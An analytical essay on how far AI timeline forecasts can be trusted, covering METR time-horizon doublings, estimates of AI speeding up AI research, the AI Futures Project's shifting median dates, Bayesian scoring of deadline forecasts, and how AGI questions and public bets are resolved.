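The number of doublings left in METR's time horizon is a rough measure of how far away the start of transformative AI is. The horizon grew from two seconds in 2019 to 27 hours in 2026, or about sixteen doublings. If a horizon of one work-month is enough for transformative AI, fewer than three doublings remain, so the forecast covers much less change than the record. If AI needs a horizon of a hundred work-years, the forecast covers thirteen doublings, almost as many as the whole record. A forecast with that threshold is long-range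 relative to its evidence, even if its date is 2030.

This measure is also imperfect, because equal doublings may not be equally hard to achieve, as Fithian found for short tasks, and some of the change on the way to AGI may not appear in test scores. But it explains why two forecasts with the same date can deserve different levels of trust. "AI will do a month of software work by 2028" extends a trend a short way, whereas "AI will have cured most diseases by 2033" depends on the same trend, on the spread of AI through medicine, and on whatever happens in between.

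### What if AI speeds up its own progress?

Another difficulty with the forecast of a compressed century is that it relies on feedback, in which AI does more of the research that makes AI better. If that happens, progress will depart from the trend that made the forecast seem plausible. Farmer and Lafond's results support extending a steady trend by a few years, but not a forecast that progress will soon accelerate sharply.

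Feedback causes such a bend only if AI speeds up research by more than the work needed for further improvements grows. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability makes research 20% faster, but the next doubling takes 10% more work because researchers have already found the easiest improvements. Each doubling then takes about 8% less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If the next doubling takes 30% more work instead, each one takes about 8% longer, and progress slows even though AI is helping more and more. We can't tell from a long period of steady growth which effect will be larger.

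The latest AI Futures Project forecast depends less on this feedback than one might expect. Several of its simpler methods assume no further acceleration. One extends the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run, and gives July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Others give dates up to mid-2028. But these methods treat the unusually fast progress of the past year as the normal rate, so they depend on that acceleration being real and lasting.

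AI companies' reports differ on whether feedback has begun. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's own index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed its new model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

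A month later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) produced the estimate behind the AI Futures Project's new forecast. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

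If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, as METR guessed, the speed-up from AI alone is about 1.7, which matches the AI Futures Project's estimate. If we use METR's figure for all developers, the same calculation gives 1.3. In that case, Google's result and METR's would not be far apart, since a company could easily miss an effect of that size in its own data. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic is ahead.

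Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive. The group responded by keeping only the model runs that matched METR's estimate. Those runs give a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher.

This method is reasonable if METR's estimate is accurate. But that estimate is very uncertain, so when it disagrees with the model, the error may be in the estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3, and the model had presumably assigned higher probabilities to smaller speed-ups. By keeping only the fast runs, the group gave those earlier probabilities very little weight. A simpler model by Kwa, with eight parameters, predicted in February 2026 that AI would do 99% of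 AI research in about 2032. Both models allow for AI to speed up research, but their predictions are about five years apart.

Defenders of short timelines have a good reply to the complaint that they are predicting something with no precedent. Even a large, unprecedented event can have ordinary causes that people can measure beforehand. When Enrico Fermi's team was building the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, no one had ever made a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, so the team had no past cases to count. But they measured how neutrons multiplied in smaller piles of uranium and graphite, and then in the reactor itself as they added each layer, and they correctly predicted when it would be large enough to sustain the reaction. Their forecast was reliable because the process that would cause the chain reaction was already under way and they were measuring it.

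If AI is now speeding up AI research, observers can in principle measure the speedup without waiting for its effects on the economy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that, by July, Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz thinks people should have changed their forecasts months before the review, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was moving. A forecast for 2027 that rests on such evidence is partly a claim about the present.

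Fermi's team, however, knew what threshold to look for. A chain reaction sustains itself when each fission causes, on average, at least one more. The equivalent for AI is that each improvement speeds up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder, and nobody has measured both effects precisely. The best direct test of how much AI speeds up work has become less useful as AI has improved. METR used to assign developers at random to work with or without AI, and found that the AI of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models speed them up, but that the trials no longer give reliable figures. Some developers refuse to take part or hold back tasks they expect AI to help with, and many now run several agents at once.

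Outsiders also can't examine most of the Anthropic evidence that METR found most informative, because the company removed it, saying that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Publishing more would let others check METR's reasoning, but it might not settle whether the true acceleration is closer to 1.3 or to 3.

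## When will short timeline claims be settled, and what would a miss show?

Defenders of short timelines can respond to these disagreements by telling everyone to wait. If a forecaster says AGI will arrive by 2030, we should know by 2031 whether the forecast was right.

The dates given in some short timeline claims are already arriving. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Anthropic expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. These systems would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, and reason through complex tasks for days or weeks. By December 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, but even Claude Fable 5.2 failed at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Optimists and sceptics could both find support in these results, so a near date doesn't guarantee that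 a claim will be clearly settled.

### Who gets credit for a near date?

The claim that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030 and the claim that it won't will be settled on the same day. A sceptic who makes the second claim runs the same risk of being publicly wrong, so the near date is no reason to prefer the first.

"AGI will arrive around 2060" is a long-range forecast. It can't be confirmed for more than thirty years, though an earlier arrival could prove it wrong at any time. Anyone who makes it has to explain why AGI should come in 2060 and not in 2045 or 2090. It is open to the same doubts as any other forecast of that length, so a critic who rejects short timelines because long-range forecasting is unreliable can't then rely on a date like this.

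Short timeline claims can be tested soon, but that doesn't make them probable. "This lottery ticket will win on Saturday" is also easy to test, and it is almost certainly false. Doubting a 2060 forecast doesn't make an early date probable either. If we stop trusting the reasons for 2060, the probability we gave it could go to 2090 or "never" as easily as to 2030. We need evidence about the next few years to move it to 2030.

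Most careful timelines also extend well beyond what we can test soon. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each gave dates for the first automated coder, an AI that its developer would choose to keep over all its human software engineers.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
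| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

By April 2030, the period Kokotajlo thought likely will be nearly over, but only about half of Lifland's probability distribution will have passed. Lifland gave a 40% chance to the forty years after January 2030, so a large part of this well-known short timeline was a long-range forecast.

### How much can a deadline show?

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 10%. We trust them equally at first, meaning that we think each is equally likely to have the better picture of AI. Bayes' rule gives our trust in the first forecaster after the deadline:

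- If AGI arrives, it is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%.
- If AGI doesn't arrive, it is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or 31%.

Arrival would change our trust more than a miss would, because the two forecasters disagreed more about arrival in relative terms. The first gave arrival a 60% chance, six times the second's 10%. The second gave non-arrival a 90% chance, only 2.25 times the first's 40%. A miss is therefore evidence against the 60% forecast, but it still leaves the first forecaster with almost a third of the trust we divide between the two.

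The effect of a miss depends heavily on how confident the claim was. In the next table, the second forecaster stays at 10% while the first forecaster's probability varies.

| First forecaster's probability | Trust in the first if AGI arrives | Trust in the first if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 47% |
| 60% | 86% | 31% |
| 95% | 90% | 5% |

A forecaster who says only that AGI has a substantial chance of arriving by 2030 loses almost no credibility if it doesn't, so the deadline hardly tests the claim. By the same calculation, if there is no automated coder by April 2030, someone who trusted Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August forecasts equally should lower their trust in Kokotajlo's to about 17%.

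On the day of the deadline, we also can't tell a near miss from a complete failure. If AGI arrives in 2032, the 60% forecast will look much better than it did at the end of 2030. We also can't tell from a miss alone what the forecasters got wrong. At the recent rate, METR's task time horizon would reach one work-year around September 2028. If it gets there and AI still can't replace researchers, forecasters probably set the threshold too low. If it stops at a work-week, they were wrong to expect the trend to continue.

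Intermediate forecasts can provide evidence sooner. Suppose the same two forecasters also answer five questions about next year. The first gives each event a 70% chance, the second gives each 50%, and four of the five happen. If the questions are independent, our trust in the first forecaster rises from 50% to 70%. If AGI then fails to arrive by 2030, our trust falls back to about 51%.

A single surprise can be stronger evidence than a missed 2030 deadline would be in the example above. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published its solution in September. That outcome favors anyone who had said 20% over those forecasters by a factor of four.

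Intermediate results help test timeline claims only when forecasters disagree about them for the same reasons they disagree about AGI. In the AI Digest's survey, people with short and long timelines predicted the 2025 results about equally well, so those results gave little reason to prefer either group. A forecaster can also get several answers right from one correct guess, such as that the fast trend of 2024 would continue.

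A detailed scenario offers more predictions to check, but the result depends on how they are combined. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) averaged over categories of predictions to estimate that progress was at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 65%, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace, partly because of new data, but it had also stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, some of which had been too optimistic. It judged that the scenario had been wrong about China, which had apparently not merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

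### When the date keeps moving

The AI Futures Project has published the history of its many date changes. Changing a date as it approaches may seem like a way to avoid the test, so the table shows the dates by which the project's two best-known forecasters, at different times, gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The figures up to January 2026 come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

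| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | Near the end of 2027 | Near the end of 2027 |

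Some entries are rough. The 2018 figure is a guess based on Kokotajlo's 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The April 2026 entries were calculated by subtracting a year and a half, the amount the AI Futures Project said its medians had moved. The last row is based on the 35–65% chance that Lifland and colleagues gave to top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

*AI 2027* kept 2027 as its date even though Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 during the writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was still his most likely year and that changing the story would have been annoying. It suggests reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. If 2027 passes without AGI, that will be weak evidence against what the authors believed in April 2025, but stronger evidence against their November 2026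 forecast that a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027.

When the group's timelines lengthened, newspapers confused different kinds of date. Four, including the Guardian, compared the old most likely year, 2027, with the date a new model gave when every input was set to its median, which can differ from the model's median date. They also implied that this date was Kokotajlo's view, although the model used Lifland's inputs. The Washington Post also compared 2027 with Kokotajlo's new medians. His median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, so starting from 2027 made the delay look about a year longer than it was.

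A general test of honest updating is whether a forecaster's probability for a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, drifts in a predictable direction. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it should not, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If they say 30% today but expect next year's evidence to raise this to 40%, they already have a reason to say 40%.

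Median dates don't follow this rule. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year. The median is always about six and a half years away, so after five years without the event, an honest forecaster will have pushed the date back by five years. The chance that the event happens within a fixed four-year period starts at 34% and falls to 27% after one uneventful year. But there was also a 10% chance that the event would happen that year, raising the probability to 100%. The weighted average of the two outcomes is still 34%, so there was no predictable drift.

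A forecaster whose predicted date moves back a year every year may therefore know very little about timing, and isn't necessarily dishonest. If the forecaster does know that little, presenting the median as a deadline is misleading.

Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later during 2025, far more than the passing of one year would explain. His reasons included an argument from Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between test scores and real work, and progress that was slower than in *AI 2027*. In 2026 his median moved about three years earlier, so it has not always receded as time passed.

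Lifland's record raises a different worry, that he was updating too slowly. From 2021 to April 2025, his median moved from 2060 to 2031, and every change was towards an earlier date. In 2021 he had deliberately leaned towards later dates because he thought people interested in AI were biased towards early ones. He then found that he had badly underestimated progress on tests. A run of surprising news could also explain so many moves in one direction, and one person's record isn't enough to rule that out.

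Forecasters can also update too much. In January 2025, Kokotajlo gave AGI roughly an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A year later his estimate was well below that, and in November 2026 it was back to between 35% and 65%. For a well-calibrated forecaster who starts at probability *p*, the squared changes in the estimate add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the question resolves. For a starting probability of 50%, that is 0.25. Moving from 50% to 20% and back adds up to 0.18 and leaves the forecaster no closer to an answer. This can easily happen once by chance, but a forecaster who keeps doing it is probably overreacting to news.

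The AI Futures Project had become "somewhat more confident" in August, partly because forecasts based on time horizons, coding speed and revenue gave similar dates. Three months later, METR reported results that the group's model had not predicted. The agreement between the three methods was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same people had chosen the inputs for all of them. The group acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously drawn towards its existing views.

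More evidence doesn't always make forecasters more certain. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that another year of data should reduce its uncertainty on average, but that the uncertainty could grow if AGI seemed further away, because the probability would spread over more years. Forecasters can also have reason to lower the probability of an early date while raising that of a later one. In 2025 Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI research would be fully automated before 2028. He saw a reasonable case for raising his probability that it would happen by 2033, but thought other evidence outweighed it.

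Crowd forecasts have moved too. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 in October 2025 and April 2030 again in December 2026. The site's date for a less demanding milestone, "weakly general AI", moved later. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cites an old Metaculus estimate that the milestone would arrive on 18 October 2025. At the end of that month, the estimate on the Metaculus question, Anthony's (2020) *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, was 17 October 2027.

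Forecasters who change their predicted dates are easier to trust if they said in advance what evidence would change them, keep their old probabilities available for people to score, and sometimes move a date earlier. After several misses, we should also expect them to change their method or widen their uncertainty. Elon Musk promised self-driving cars year after year and mostly changed only the year in his prediction.

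### How will anyone know that AGI has arrived?

Companies increasingly claim to be close to AGI, but, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* discusses, people don't agree on what it is. Question writers deal with this by replacing the idea with tests. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which has attracted about 1,900 forecasters, is still open. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies its rules, a single system must be able to:

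- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which expert questioning by text, image and audio fails to expose it as a machine;
- control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions;
- score at least 75% on every subject in a broad question-and-answer test, and 90% on average;
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

The system must also be "unified", so that it could, for example, describe its progress while building the car. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts the author chooses.

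These rules are much clearer than "human-level AI", but they measure something slightly different. An AI that could do every office job might fail because it handled a robot arm badly, and an AI that passed all four tests could still be unable to run a project for six months. The second and third ways of resolving the question also still depend on human judgement.

Tests can also stop measuring what they were meant to measure. Weakly general AI had four criteria, and Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports business professor Ethan Mollick's view that AI had met three of them by February 2026. GPT-3 had passed a test of working out what pronouns refer to, GPT-4 had scored well enough on a college entrance exam, and GPT-4.5 had passed a weak Turing test. The remaining criterion was to play an old Atari game. The pronoun test was meant to require common sense, but few people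 think that GPT-3 understood the world. Meeting the last criterion may now depend mostly on whether anyone bothers to train a general system to play the game.

Other questions avoid having to define AGI by asking whether a company or government will say it has been achieved. A market described in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays out if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has achieved AGI, and puts the chance at 44%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a national government would declare by July 2026 that AGI had been achieved in its country. A declaration of "superintelligence" would not have counted unless it also used the term AGI. Such questions are easy to settle, but a company could announce AGI for commercial reasons or avoid the term for legal ones.

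Public bets have the same difficulties, but they also reveal something about how confident people are. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of today's AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage is risking $20,000 to win $2,000, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is about 91% (20,000/22,000). If he accepted the odds because he thought his chance was at least that high, a loss would be strong evidence against his forecast.

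A bet on economic growth sets a much lower bar. In August 2026, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that real US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count. MacAskill's side breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20%. They would have good reason to take the bet if they thought the probability was 25%, and losing would show little about whether that estimate was sensible.

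This is the best of these tests for transformative AI, because it measures an economic effect using statistics that no bettor controls. But AI could change society enormously without producing a year of 15% growth, and winning money may matter less to people in an economy growing that fast.

Bettors may not care about a bet that takes too long to settle. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* therefore proposed a series of two-year contracts running until the final date. Its tasks ranged from mathematics tests to washing dishes and driving a Tesla. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* adds that the sceptics would lose if AI managed just two of the tasks by the end of 2025. Bettors can thus agree on every task and still disagree about whether two successes would be strong evidence about AGI.

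Finally, a forecast can depend on a condition that fails. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that its forecasts allowed for government restrictions, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. The condition is reasonable, because AGI could be technically close even if a government halted AI development. But it could also be used to excuse a failed forecast. The group itself calls for a pause, and if AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, people could argue about whether some delay or regulation was a "substantial" slowdown.

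A short timeline claim deserves credit for being soon testable only if it states:

- the event, in terms that a sceptic would also accept as AGI or transformative AI;
- the date, and whether it is a deadline, a median or the most likely year;
- the probability by that date;
- who will decide, what evidence they will use, and what happens if a test becomes obsolete;
- any condition, such as no deliberate slowdown, and how to tell whether it has failed;
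- some earlier results that the forecaster expects and people with longer timelines don't.
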